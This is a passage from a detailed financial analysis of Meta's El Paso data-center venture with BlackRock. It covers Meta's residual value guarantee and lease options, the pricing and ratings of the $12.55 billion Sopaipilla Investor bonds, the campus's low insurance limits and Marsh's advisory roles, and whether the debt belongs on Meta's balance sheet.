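If the market stays bad, renewing only postpones most of the guarantee payment, and Meta should leave unless four more years in the campus are worth at least $5.4 billion to it. But if the market recovers, Meta gets those four years for almost nothing beyond what it would have paid to leave. Meta might therefore stay through a slump that it expected to be temporary, even with half the buildings idle. (The figures leave out taxes, maintenance, the time value of money and Meta's 20% stake, but these don't change the basic logic.)

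In the $12 billion case, Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if it left, so it should renew only if the space is worth the rent.

Meta could also renew the lease, keep its servers running and sell the computing power to other companies instead of using it itself or leaving the campus. This would not require a new tenant or a valuation. On the July earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta already had "quite a number of offers" for its computing capacity, at a meaningful premium over what Meta had paid (Meta, 2026).

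### Who else could use a gigawatt in El Paso?

The option to leave is worth much less if nobody else wants the campus. Very few companies could rent a gigawatt of capacity. The most likely are other hyperscalers and the largest AI developers, and they design data centers around their own equipment. BlackRock could attract more potential tenants by renting the buildings separately, but that would take longer, and each new tenant would need a share of the power.

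If the whole industry had too much computing capacity, the guarantee would be expensive just when Meta wanted to leave. Meta could leave cheaply if the rest of the industry did not share its problem, for example if its AI products failed while competitors still badly needed data center space.

Leaving might not end Meta's local obligations either. Texas regulators required it to pay all the costs of the McCloud gas plant next door, and those costs could outlast a four-year lease. A new tenant might agree to take them over, but it would have more bargaining power if it knew Meta would otherwise have to keep paying.

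The best reason to expect the campus to hold its value is that sites with enough electricity are scarce. This one needs McCloud to cover even a little over a third of its load. By 2032 the campus should have buildings, network connections, permits and a power supply. A company in a hurry might pay more than construction cost for it to avoid starting from scratch elsewhere.

Meta's executives described this kind of shortage in July. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the industry had historically underbuilt and that she expected capacity to remain tight for the foreseeable future. Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Both had a reason to emphasize demand because they were explaining heavy spending to investors, but an offer above cost is better evidence than a forecast.

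Still, those offers were for working computers in 2026. If Meta left, it would leave behind buildings without servers, and not before 2032. Li said that "near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity" and that planning for 2028 and beyond focused on flexibility because so much could change. The shortage makes it plausible that another company would want the El Paso data center, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would pay $11 billion for it.

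Lenders do not seem to have relied on scarcity alone. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for Hyperion. If they had been sure that an empty campus would sell for more than its debt, they would not have cared so much about a promise to cover the difference. Meta made the same connection in its Hyperion announcement, which presented the guarantee as a way "to balance this optionality in a cost-efficient manner".

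### What happens after year 16?

The guarantee covers only the first 16 years, and the last bonds mature around year 20. This looks like a gap of four years in which the bondholders have no protection. Using the assumptions above, with equal annual payments and a lease from late 2028, the schedule would be roughly this:

| End of lease year | Approximate date | Bonds outstanding | Meta's position |
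|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Late 2032 | $11.3 billion | First chance to leave |
| 8 | Late 2036 | $9.5 billion | Second chance |
| 12 | Late 2040 | $7.2 billion | Third chance |
| 16 | Late 2044 | $4.1 billion | Last chance; guarantee ends |
| 20 | Late 2048 | 0 | Lease ends |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the guarantee ends just as Meta makes its last renewal decision. If Meta renews for the final four years, it owes rent for all of them, so the bondholders would have a firm lease in place of the guarantee until their debt matures. Sopaipilla Investor's share of that rent would be about $4.9 billion, enough to repay the remaining $4.1 billion of debt with interest.

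If Meta leaves at the end of year 16, it would probably announce its departure within the guarantee's 16-year window, because tenants normally give notice months before a lease expires. But the contracts would also have to make clear whether the valuation and the other conditions must fall within that window. A bondholder should want that settled in writing, because a difference of a few weeks could decide who bears a loss of billions of dollars.

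The bondholders' risk also depends on the repayment schedule. Proximo describes the notes as amortizing, so Sopaipilla Investor repays principal along the way, but a lump sum could still be due at the end. If $3 billion were due in November 2048, the bondholders would have no guarantee and would depend on BlackRock finding a new lender, a buyer or a tenant for a 20-year-old campus. A start date before November 2028 would create a shorter gap, since the last lease could expire some months before the bonds mature.

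### How different is this from borrowing?

Suppose Meta had built the campus itself with borrowed money, still owed $11 billion at the end of year four, and then sold the campus to repay the loan. The table compares that outcome with Meta leaving as a tenant under an $11 billion guarantee. Amounts are in billions of dollars and exclude Meta's 20% stake.

| Value of the campus | Meta as owner with an $11 billion loan | Meta as tenant with the guarantee |
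|---|---|---|
| 12 | Gains 1 | Pays 0 |
| 9 | Loses 2 | Pays 2 |
| 5 | Loses 6 | Pays 6 |

For the first 16 years, Meta's guarantee leaves it with most of the risk that the campus loses value. If the value falls, Meta pays as much under the guarantee as it would lose if it owned the campus and had financed it with a loan. An owner would also keep any gain in value, but because Meta is a tenant, most of that gain goes to BlackRock's funds.

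The guarantee has some advantages for Meta over a loan. If Meta had borrowed the $11 billion, it would owe the full amount whatever happened and would have to find a buyer for the data center to get any of it back. Under the guarantee, it owes at most the shortfall, and nothing if the conditions are not met. Meta also has no principal to repay, although its rent covers the principal of Sopaipilla Investor's bonds for as long as it remains a tenant.

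Some of Meta's costs do not depend on how useful the campus turns out to be. It has to contribute its $2.8 billion share of development costs and pay about $6.4 billion of rent for the first four years, along with taxes, insurance and maintenance if the leases are triple-net. The contracts may make exceptions for a disaster or a very long delay.

The guarantee could add as much as $13 billion, bringing Meta's maximum exposure to about $22 billion. Meta would owe the full $13 billion only if the campus became worthless before the threshold began to fall. Meta calculates its maximum exposure to Hyperion the same way, by adding its equity, its remaining contributions, the initial rent and the full threshold of the guarantee. At the end of March 2026, it reported $45.99 billion. These are worst cases, and Meta considers guarantee payments at Hyperion "not probable". But Moody's has warned, according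 to Capacity, that short leases and residual value guarantees can make a hyperscaler's obligations look smaller than they effectively are. If Meta stayed in El Paso for all 20 years at $1.6 billion a year, it would pay $32 billion in rent, but it is committed to only the first $6.4 billion today.

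## What did the bond investors buy, and why did it yield 7.5%?

Sopaipilla Investor, the BlackRock holding company, sold $12.55 billion of bonds in late July 2026. The bonds are a single series with a final maturity of November 2048. They yielded 7.534%, which was 2.875 percentage points more than Treasuries. Interest comes to about $945 million in the first full year.

The bonds mature in 2048, but Sopaipilla Investor repays principal along the way. With equal annual payments from late 2028, investors would get the average dollar of principal back about 15 years after the sale. This may be why the banks set the spread against the 10-year Treasury, a benchmark reported in 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news item on the offering. Subtracting the 2.875-point spread from the bonds' 7.534% yield leaves 4.66%, close to the 10-year Treasury's closing yield of 4.68% on 30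 July, according to Brumby and Schatzberg in *CoreWeave Gets Caught in an AI Implosion; FOMC’s Decision Unleashes Steeper Curve*. The 30-year Treasury yielded 5.2% that day. Against a 15-year Treasury, the spread would probably have been a little narrower than 2.875 points.

### Who could buy the bonds?

Sopaipilla Investor used Rule 144A, a US securities rule that lets large institutions trade bonds not registered for public sale. The borrower sells the bonds to banks, which immediately resell them to institutions managing at least $100 million, according to the technology news site The Information. This is faster than a public offering and requires less disclosure. The buyers presumably saw the detailed terms of Meta's leases and guarantee, but the public has not.

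The disadvantage for the borrower is having fewer potential buyers. The main US bond index leaves out private placements, so funds that track it don't need to buy them, and some other investors' rules forbid buying them. Even so, the investment-grade part of the 144A market is worth roughly $3.5 trillion. In the summer of 2026, The Information counted $71.9 billion of debt that data center developers and AI cloud companies had sold there since May 2025. El Paso's bonds equal more than a sixth of that.

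Ordinary savers can't buy 144A bonds directly, but they can own them through mutual funds. The Pimco Income Fund held $4.2 billion of the Hyperion bonds at the end of March 2026, and roughly a third of the fund's assets are in share classes sold to retail investors.

### What secures them?

The rating agency Fitch calls the bonds "senior secured notes", while S&P pointed to the lack of a direct asset pledge, according to The DESK. Both can be right, because a borrower can pledge something other than buildings. Sopaipilla Investor's main asset is its 80% stake in the venture, so the bonds are almost certainly secured by that stake and the cash in the company's accounts.

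If Sopaipilla Investor stopped paying, the bondholders could take over its stake and become Meta's majority partner. Unlike a mortgage lender, they could not seize and sell one of the buildings. They would also be paid only after anyone with a direct claim on the venture, such as an unpaid contractor or the tax office. Lenders in this position usually insist on strict limits on borrowing by the underlying company.

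The $12.55 billion in bonds equals 112% of the $11.2 billion that BlackRock's side owes for development. The Information reports that traditional project loans usually cover 60% to 80% of a project's cost, and some 144A deals reach 90% to 95%. The bond investors were relying on Meta's promises more than on the buildings.

### How does Meta's rent reach a bondholder?

Suppose an insurer bought $10 million of the bonds, and Meta pays the $1.6 billion a year of rent estimated earlier. If the venture has no significant expenses, it sends $320 million to Meta, which owns 20%, and $1.28 billion to Sopaipilla Investor. About $1.23 billion of that goes to the bondholders. The insurer receives roughly $983,000 a year. In the first year, $753,000 of that is interest and $230,000 is principal. By the last year, more than $910,000 is principal.

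BlackRock's funds get what remains, about $50 million in this example. That is a small difference between two large estimates, so the actual amount could be much larger or smaller.

Sopaipilla Investor has to pay interest out of the money it raised until the rent begins. The Hyperion bonds involved a longer wait, with four years of construction planned before any lease payments, according to The Star's *Meta seeks data centre financing for AI deal* (2025).

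### Why did the agencies rate the bonds so highly?

S&P gave the bonds a preliminary A+ rating, and Fitch said it expected to assign AA-. Agencies issue provisional ratings before a sale and normally confirm them once they have the final contracts. Published coverage of the sale reports only the provisional ratings.

S&P grades Meta AA- and treats the El Paso bonds as a slightly weaker form of Meta debt. It reasoned similarly about Hyperion. Its analysts considered that project fairly risky in itself but thought Meta's backing reduced the risk, partly because of the residual value guarantee, The Information reported. Fitch's expected grade for the El Paso bonds is AA-, the same as S&P's grade for Meta.

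Because the bonds depend on Meta, S&P would probably downgrade them if it downgraded Meta, even if the campus was finished and full of servers. Twenty-two years is a long time for a technology company to keep a high rating. S&P has already cut Oracle to BBB-, one notch above junk, citing the strain of AI spending and Oracle's reliance on a few customers, according to Capacity.

The bonds' yield looks high for these ratings. A tradable basket of debt that Goldman Sachs had assembled from 18 AI-related junk issuers yielded 7.45% on average, according to debtserious's *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. El Paso's A+ bonds yielded slightly more. The comparison is rough because the junk bonds probably mature much sooner, but investors clearly wanted a higher yield than A+ bonds usually pay.

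A weaker tenant would have made the debt much more expensive. In July, Galaxy Digital sold $3.5 billion of secured bonds at 10% for a data center leased entirely to CoreWeave, a junk-rated company that rents out AI computing power. That rate is about 2.5 percentage points higher than El Paso's, and much of the difference must come from the tenant being CoreWeave instead of Meta.

### What happens to the bonds if Meta leaves?

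If Meta left the whole campus at the end of year four, about $11.3 billion of the bonds would still be outstanding under the assumed repayment schedule. The rent would stop, and interest would keep accruing at about $71 million a month while the venture looked for a buyer or a new tenant.

If a sale and the guarantee together brought in enough, Sopaipilla Investor could repay the bonds early. The bondholders would get all their principal back but lose the 7.5% interest they had expected into the 2040s. If the insurer in the example reinvested its roughly $9 million at 5%, it would earn about $228,000 less in the first year than the bonds would have paid. Investors who had paid more than face value for the bonds would also lose the difference.

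The bonds could instead stay outstanding while a new tenant paid the rent. The bondholders would then depend on a company they had not chosen, and the agencies would have to rate the debt again. Meta and BlackRock have not published the terms that determine which outcome would occur, or said how large a reserve would cover interest in the meantime.

Investors therefore can't be sure how long they will earn 7.5%. They could earn it until 2048, or only until Meta's first chance to leave, around 2032. If they are repaid early, they might also have to reinvest at lower rates, since a slump severe enough to make Meta give up a gigawatt of capacity could easily bring interest rates down.

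### How did the sale go?

Banks usually open a bond sale with a generous spread and narrow it as orders come in. Gambale and Barbuscia reported that the first guidance for this sale was about 2.875 percentage points, and the final spread was also 2.875. Narrowing it by a quarter of a point would have saved about $31 million in the first full year.

Demand was too weak for that. Orders had reached $20 billion on Friday 24 July, 1.6 times the amount for sale, compared with an average of nearly four times for bond sales in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Other reports put the orders at $17 billion. The two figures may come from different moments, because investors add and withdraw orders throughout a sale.

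Demand was somewhat stronger than the ratio suggests. Investors often order more of a popular bond than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, which inflates the average ratio. Matching that average would also have required about $50 billion of orders for a single borrower that had never sold a bond. The banks found buyers for all the bonds, including the $273 million they added to the original amount.

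On Monday 27 July, dealers quoted the bonds at a spread of around 2.6 points, lower than at the sale, in the "gray market", where investors trade new bonds before official trading starts. Because the bonds are repaid on a mortgage-like schedule, a fall of that size in the spread raises their price by a little over 2%, or nearly $300 million across the whole issue. The banks might have been able to sell the bonds at a slightly lower yield. But buyers had reason to insist on a good price, because SpaceX's first investment-grade bonds had fallen soon after their sale in June, leaving investors with large paper losses.

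BlackRock's timing was fortunate, because later that week Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed to make large bets on AI suppliers, collapsed. Brumby and Schatzberg describe a sharp rise in the cost of insuring technology companies' debt against default. CoreWeave, which was trying to borrow $2.6 billion for a data center, had to raise the spread it offered from a range of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points to 5.5. Orders for that loan then reportedly jumped to $9 billion, so lenders were still willing to fund AI projects if the spread was high enough.

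News coverage of the Sopaipilla bonds' price largely ended after the first days of trading, and the wider market is only an indirect guide to how they did through December. Hoffman's *US IG Wrap* (2026) reported that sentiment toward data centers had turned positive by 21 August. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that a month later investors were again cautious about bonds from AI-related companies, while bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. Neither report shows whether the Sopaipilla bonds' early gain lasted.

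### Where does the 7.5% come from?

The US government was paying about 4.66% to borrow for ten years, so most of the 7.5% yield has nothing to do with El Paso. The rest can be roughly broken down by comparing the bonds with other Meta-backed debt. When the Hyperion bonds were issued, they paid about one percentage point more than Meta's own bonds, according to The Information. El Paso's bonds yielded about 0.4 points more at launch than a Hyperion bond.

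| Part of the yield | Percentage points | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.66 | $585 million |
| Extra yield on Meta's own bonds | About 1.5 | $185 million |
| Extra for borrowing through a holding company | About 1.0 | $125 million |
| Extra for El Paso over Hyperion | About 0.4 | $50 million |

The 1.5 points are what is left after subtracting the other parts from 7.534%. The holding-company premium dates from October 2025 and may have grown since, which would make the share for Meta's own credit smaller.

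Oil prices and the war in Iran probably affected the bond's yield mainly by raising Treasury yields. Oil prices jumped in the week of the sale as the war escalated. Expensive energy tends to raise inflation, which leads investors to want higher interest on all bonds. Debtserious noted that surging energy prices had hit government bonds around the world, with British yields above 5% and the US 30-year yield close to its highest since 2007. On 29 July, three of the Federal Reserve's twelve voters wanted to raise interest rates. Any company borrowing long-term that week would have paid more for this reason, whatever its industry.

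The unusual structure helps explain the extra percentage point of yield for borrowing through a holding company. The bondholders have no mortgage on the property, they may be repaid early, and they hold bonds that many funds can't buy or don't have to. Investors could want more yield for these reasons without thinking Meta is likely to default.

Default risk can explain only a small part of the 2.875-point spread. Suppose bondholders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption for corporate bonds. The spread would then compensate them for a default probability of about 4.8% a year, or slightly more than 50% over 15 years. Borrowers with A+ ratings have historically defaulted far less often than that. Those odds would be hard to defend for Meta, even for a pessimist about AI, because its advertising business is very profitable.

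That leaves the glut of technology debt as the best explanation for much of the remaining spread. Capacity cites estimates that AI-related debt was growing by roughly $100 billion a quarter, a pace that the UBS strategist Matthew Mish said "would make anyone familiar with credit cycles raise an eyebrow." Meta's outstanding debt had grown by $55 billion in a year, and the average spread on it had widened by about 0.45 points, according to The DESK. Big investors limit how much they hold of any one company or industry, so a fund that already held plenty of Meta and Hyperion bonds needed an incentive, such as a higher yield, to buy El Paso's.

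The 0.4-point gap with Hyperion is good evidence for this. Both sets of bonds depend on Meta's rent and guarantee through a similar structure, so a general dislike of holding companies can't explain why one yielded more. Investors can demand a discount for absorbing $12.55 billion of new bonds at once that they couldn't get when buying a few old ones. The early rally also fits, because such a discount tends to shrink once investors have absorbed the new supply.

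Capacity instead emphasizes project-specific risk, arguing that investors now expected El Paso to depend more on its own economics. This may be partly right, since El Paso was at an earlier stage of construction than Hyperion and its documents may differ. But the yield on the Hyperion bond had also risen by then, from 6.6% at issue to about 7.1%, so much of the repricing had affected Meta's older project too.

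Alphabet's new spending plans made the supply problem look worse. In the week of the sale, it raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to Payden & Rygel's *Data Center Deluge* (2026). The increase is about the cost of one El Paso campus, so it can't have mattered much by itself, but it suggested that more bonds were coming. Morgan Stanley has estimated that technology companies and their partners could need as much as $800 billion of private credit for specific projects by 2028. Anyone who buys a long bond in 2026 and later wants to sell it will have to compete with those new bonds.

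Doubts about AI demand are hard to separate from the glut, because investors who doubt that the spending will pay off also want less of the debt. The news that week was mixed. Payden & Rygel noted that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year and its backlog of orders had nearly quadrupled, which suggests that demand was strong. But Wellington Management, a large investment firm, considered most AI data center debt unattractive, according to debtserious. It complained that spreads were at least two points narrower than four or five years earlier, while loans had risen from 60% of a project's value to 90%. By that standard, El Paso's 7.5% yield might have been too low.

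Meta's guarantee protects the bondholders from some of this uncertainty. They would be in serious trouble only if weak AI demand also damaged Meta's ability to pay, or if the guarantee's conditions left some losses uncovered.

### Does 20-year debt pay for five-year chips?

Capacity's criticism of a "maturity mismatch" mainly concerns AI chips, which last three to five years, while the debt runs for more than 20. Capacity argues that repeating this mismatch across dozens of special-purpose vehicles puts the whole sector at risk.

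The El Paso bonds don't pay for chips, since the $14 billion budget excludes the servers. If Meta's first chips are worthless by 2032, Meta bears the loss, and the bondholders' security still includes a stake in the rest of the data center.

This answers the objection as an accounting matter, but the campus earns rent only while somebody wants to run computers in it. Over 20 years, that means buying four to seven generations of chips. The bonds depend on the later purchases without financing them, and Meta has committed to only the first four years.

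A well-maintained building shell or a large transformer can last for decades, but cooling equipment and backup batteries usually wear out sooner. Some will probably need replacing before 2048, and Meta will most likely pay for that while it is a tenant.

Changes in chip design could cost more than wear. A rack of ordinary servers traditionally drew around 10 kilowatts, while racks of AI chips can draw more than 100 and often need liquid cooling instead of air. Another change on that scale in the 2030s could make El Paso's pipes and wiring unsuitable even if the buildings were still sound. The gigawatt power connection should hold its value better, because almost any future computer will need electricity.

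The campus's age in 2048 also matters less because the debt shrinks over time. The table shows the sale price the whole campus would need to repay the bonds without Meta's guarantee. It assumes mortgage-like repayments and that Sopaipilla Investor receives 80% of the sale price.

| End of lease year | Bonds outstanding | Sale price needed | Share of the $14 billion development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
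| 4 | $11.3 billion | $14.1 billion | 101% |
| 8 | $9.5 billion | $11.9 billion | 85% |
| 12 | $7.2 billion | $9.0 billion | 64% |
| 16 | $4.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 37% |

The bondholders need the highest sale price when the campus is nearly new. To repay the debt at the end of year four, the campus would have to sell for slightly more than it cost to build. The equipment would have little wear by then, so the price would depend mainly on other companies' demand for data centers in 2032. By year 16, the campus could sell for less than 40% of its original cost and still cover the debt.

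## How is the campus insured, and what did Marsh do?

Those sale prices are for intact buildings. If a fire or storm destroyed much of the campus, insurance would pay for only a small part of the damage. Press reports in August 2026 put the finished campus's property insurance limit, the most the insurers would pay, at $450 million, or 3.2% of the $14 billion development cost.

The figures below come from 金融界's *Meta(META.US)与贝莱德(BLK.US)140亿美元数据中心陷“保险黑洞* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the reports that attributes them to people familiar with the deal.

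| Cover | Limit | Reported annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage during construction | $427 million | About $5 million |
| Property damage once the campus operates | $450 million, rising 2% a year | Not reported |
| Rent lost to construction delays | $218 million | Not reported |
| Terrorism | $645 million | Not reported |
| Liability to other people | $50 million | About $1 million |

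The construction policy is builders risk insurance, which generally covers physical loss or damage to a project during construction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The terrorism limit equals the sum of the construction and delayed-rent limits, so it probably covers both kinds of loss from an attack.

The $218 million of delay cover would replace only about seven weeks of rent on the whole campus, at the $1.6 billion a year estimated earlier. It would last much longer if only one building were delayed. The liability cover is also small for a site next to a half-billion-dollar gas plant. An accident that destroyed the plant could cost ten times the limit, although contractors usually carry their own liability insurance.

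Builders risk policies mostly cover only the core and shell of a data center, according to ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, and other policies cover the computing hardware once owners and tenants install it. Meta's servers would therefore normally be insured separately from the building.

### Why not insure all $14 billion?

Insurers base coverage limits for large data centers on probable maximum loss, an engineering estimate of the largest loss likely from an event such as a fire or a tornado. Suppose a campus has ten buildings worth $1.4 billion each, far enough apart that a fire in one can't reach the next. If engineers think the worst likely fire would destroy half a building, the probable maximum loss from fire is $700 million. Insuring the whole $14 billion would cost far more, and the extra cover would pay out only in a disaster the engineers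 consider very unlikely.

El Paso suits this approach because the property covers 1,000 acres (about 1.5 square miles). Distance protects less against a tornado, which can hit several buildings in a row, so engineers model tornadoes separately. An earthquake could damage all the buildings at once. A fault runs along the Franklin Mountains in El Paso, but its large earthquakes are thousands of years apart.

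Sedat Kunt leads the US builders risk practice at Marsh, the insurance broker that worked on the El Paso deal. He told ENR, "You can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project." Each insurer limits how much it could lose at one site. Munich Re, one of the largest, offers roughly $250 million for a single data center project, according to *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026). A developer seeking $10 billion of cover would have to combine 40 or more insurers.

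Brokers have tried to make this easier by lining up groups of insurers in advance. Marsh launched such a facility, Nimbus, in June 2025, and it now offers up to $2.7 billion per project, including cover for delays and business interruption, Insurance Journal reports. Willis has assembled about $3 billion for construction, and Aon offers $3.5 billion.

Insurance against delays uses up much of this capacity. Kunt said without that coverage, Marsh could place limits of $8 billion or $9 billion if a client needed them. But lost rent on a huge campus can come close to the cost of construction, and an insurer that covers both could have to pay for both after a single fire.

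### Why is El Paso's limit so low?

The limits of the insurance market explain why El Paso isn't insured for $14 billion, but not why its coverage is only $427 million. Nimbus alone offers more than six times as much. Kunt said that for a $10 billion project he would start with $2.5 billion of coverage and refine the figure with detailed modeling. The same proportion would give El Paso $3.5 billion. S&P's Patricia Kwan estimated that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a hyperscale campus's value, at least ten times the share covered at El Paso.

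The location may account for some of the difference. Fortune (2026) reported that severe weather is the leading cause of loss among the US data centers that Zurich insures, and Snape cites Swiss Re's estimate that over 40% of US data center capacity is in areas with significant to very high tornado risk. Tornadoes are rare in the desert around El Paso. Extreme heat is common there, but it mainly raises a data center's running costs, and Meta will pay for the electricity.

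Even so, $427 million seems too low to be the largest plausible loss. The campus costs about $14 million per megawatt to build, so the policy limit would cover rebuilding about 30 of its 1,000 megawatts. A single building on a campus this size probably has more capacity than that, so one bad fire could use up the whole limit.

The reported limits may be minimums that the contracts require, and the actual policies may be larger. The 2% annual increase suggests that the limits are minimums. Companies usually renew property insurance every year at whatever limit they can get, so probably nobody has bought the policy for 2040 yet, but a contract can set a minimum that rises each year.

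It's also likely that Meta is self-insuring by choice. At the reported rate of about $5 million for $427 million of cover, a $3.5 billion limit would cost roughly $41 million a year, and probably less, because insurers charge lower rates for the top layers of cover, which rarely pay out. Meta could afford that, but insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, and a company of Meta's size can replace a burned building from its own cash. Kunt described owners as retaining "calculated risk".

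Meta has sought much more cover elsewhere. Insurance Insider US's *Meta piecing together major limit for mega data center* reported that Meta was placing several towers of insurance for its Louisiana campus, which has an insurable value of more than $20 billion. (A tower is a stack of policies in which each starts paying when the one below runs out.) The Louisiana placement makes it less likely that El Paso's limit is low because Meta couldn't find insurers.

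Self-insurance is simple for a company that owns its buildings, but BlackRock's funds own 80% of the buildings at El Paso and have put in little equity. It therefore matters a great deal whether the contracts make Meta pay for losses the insurers don't cover.

### What if a disaster destroyed $4 billion of buildings?

If a disaster shortly before the campus opens in 2028 destroyed buildings that would cost $4 billion to replace, insurers would pay $427 million for the damage, less any deductible. The venture would already have spent almost all of the $14 billion, so the remaining $3.6 billion or so would have to come from elsewhere.

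金融界 cites S&P's Viviane Gosselin on Meta's duty to pay, but the wording is ambiguous. The literal reading is that Meta must cover any gap left after the insurance payout, up to $450 million. That is also the insurance limit for the finished campus, which suggests an error in the retelling. The original point may have been that insurers pay up to $450 million and Meta covers any shortfall beyond that. Or Meta may guarantee only that $450 million will be available, and make up the difference if the insurers pay less. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

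| Meta's duty | Insurers pay | Meta pays | Nobody has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above the insurance | 0.43 | 3.57 | 0 |
| Up to $450 million above the insurance | 0.43 | 0.45 | 3.12 |
| Only enough to bring the total to $450 million | 0.43 | 0.02 | 3.55 |

The first reading is the most plausible. It fits S&P's view, quoted by The DESK, that Meta takes on much of the project's risk, and it would explain why the lenders accepted such a low limit. If either of the other readings were correct, a fire in one large building could leave the venture unable to rebuild, and BlackRock's funds would have no obvious reason to invest billions more to protect the bondholders.

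According to 金融界, S&P also warned that Meta can end the lease without penalty if a severe disaster causes a delay of more than 18 months. Replacing $4 billion of buildings could easily take that long. Meta broke ground in October 2025 and doesn't expect any capacity before 2028, and large electrical equipment often has a long waiting list.

If the rebuilding finished in time, the lease would continue and the bondholders' main risk would be missing rent. The destroyed buildings account for 29% of the campus's cost. If they account for the same share of its rent, an 18-month delay would cost the venture about $690 million, of which the delay insurance would cover $218 million. Meta might absorb the rest if it has to pay rent from a fixed date, as it does at Hyperion.

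After 18 months, the outcome depends on which leases Meta could end. If it gave up only the destroyed buildings, rent on the others would bring Sopaipilla Investor about $910 million a year, slightly less than the $945 million of interest it owes in the first full year. If Meta could leave the whole campus, the venture would have to sell what was left. If the surviving buildings sold for the $10 billion they had cost, Sopaipilla Investor's 80% share of the sale proceeds and insurance money would be about $8.3 billion, against $12.55 billion of debt. The bondholders would lose about a third of their principal, before any recovery from reserves.

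Meta's residual value guarantee could cover more than half of that loss. With a threshold of $13 billion and property worth $10 billion, Meta would owe up to $3 billion. 金融界 treats the guarantee as a replacement for insurance. But the guarantee's unpublished conditions have to be met during the first 16 years of the lease, so it might not cover a disaster before the campus opens. A right to leave "without penalty" might also mean Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee.

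The right to leave could also weaken Meta's duty to rebuild. If that duty ended with the lease, Meta could compare the cost of finishing the repairs with the cost of waiting until month 18 and leaving. It would probably still rebuild if it needed the computing capacity, so the danger for bondholders is a disaster that happens when Meta already has more than it needs.

### How much should bondholders worry?

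A loss this large is very unlikely. ENR notes that the industry has yet to see a major loss at a hyperscale data center. The reported premium is also some evidence, because insurers charging $5 million a year for $427 million of cover would lose money if they had to pay the full limit more than about once every 85 years. The disaster described above would cost more than nine times that limit.

For that reason, the insurance gap probably added little to the yield on the bonds. If a disaster with a 1-in-500 chance each year would cost bondholders a third of their money, they would need about 0.07 percentage points of extra yield to break even, compared with the bonds' spread of 2.875 points. The glut of technology debt explains the high yield and modest orders much better than the project risks 金融界 points to, which include the low insurance limits.

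S&P's A+ rating doesn't prove that the bondholders are protected from a disaster, though, because a ruinous but very rare event hardly changes the chance of default. Blackstone and KKR have turned down some AI-linked debt because it lacked comprehensive insurance, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of a *Financial Times* report.

金融界 also warns about blackouts on ERCOT, but El Paso is outside that grid. A power failure could still be expensive, especially while the McCloud gas plant has no grid connection. Insurers find it hard to price an outage that causes no physical damage. Meta would probably bear most of the loss, because its servers would stop while the buildings, and presumably the rent, were unaffected.

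### Marsh worked for both sides

An insurance broker finds insurers for a client and negotiates the terms, but doesn't pay the claims. In the July announcement, Meta said Marsh provided it with "project risk analysis and insurance services", and named Marsh as one of BlackRock's three technical advisers, with Charles River Associates and Turner & Townsend. According to 金融界, the project chose its cover on Marsh's advice.

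Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan arranged the financing, not Marsh. Among Meta's other advisers, Arup provided independent engineering services and Arthur D. Little studied the commercial case. Several law firms also worked on the deal. Marsh's statement, reported in *Marsh provides risk and insurance services for Meta’s Texas AI data centre* (Mixides, 2026), was mostly about the growth of digital infrastructure and gave no details of the El Paso policies.

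金融界 cites unnamed legal advisers who warn that a broker may have a conflict of interest if, like Marsh, it helps several parties to a deal divide up the risks and also sells them the insurance.

Meta and BlackRock wanted different things from the insurance. As the tenant, Meta probably pays the premiums, so it has a reason to keep the limits low. BlackRock's funds own most of the buildings and would normally want higher limits, unless Meta has to pay for all uninsured damage. An adviser that had arranged Meta's cover would find it awkward to tell BlackRock, also its client, that the cover was too small.

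Brokers often earn a commission on premiums, which would give Marsh a reason to recommend more insurance, not less. The two premiums that 金融界 reports add up to only about $6 million a year. If Marsh did favor one client, the more plausible motive would be to keep Meta's business, since Meta is building many other campuses that will need insurance.

The companies disclosed both of Marsh's roles in the announcement, so BlackRock knew about the potential conflict. It also had two other technical advisers to consult. But the announcement doesn't show what Marsh advised BlackRock about, whether separate teams handled the two clients, or whether anyone independent of Marsh reviewed the insurance limits for BlackRock.

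## Why does the debt stay off Meta's balance sheet?

The $12.55 billion of bonds does not appear on Meta's balance sheet because Sopaipilla Investor is the borrower. But US accounting rules sometimes make a company record property and debts that legally belong to someone else, and Meta's ties to the El Paso project are close enough to raise the question of whether it must do so. Meta owns a fifth of the venture, manages the construction, will be the only tenant and guarantees much of the campus's value.

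Two sets of rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) matter here. ASC 810 covers when a company must treat another entity as part of itself. ASC 842 covers leases, including leases of buildings that don't exist yet.

### Does Meta control the venture?

A company that controls another has to consolidate it, adding all of the other's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. For an ordinary business, control usually means a majority of the votes, so a 20% owner wouldn't consolidate. Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had kept debts in entities that outsiders controlled on paper. In 2003 FASB responded with separate rules for variable interest entities (VIEs).

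Roughly, a variable interest entity (VIE) is one whose owners have put in too little equity for it to run without other support, lack the usual control, or don't bear the usual losses. The El Paso venture probably qualifies because Meta's guarantee protects its owners from part of any fall in the campus's value. Meta already treats the Hyperion venture as a VIE.

A VIE's "primary beneficiary" has to consolidate it. Under ASC 810, a company is the primary beneficiary only if both of these are true:

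- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

Meta easily meets the condition about losses and benefits, since it could owe up to $13 billion under the guarantee. The outcome therefore depends on Meta's power over the data center, which also seems substantial.

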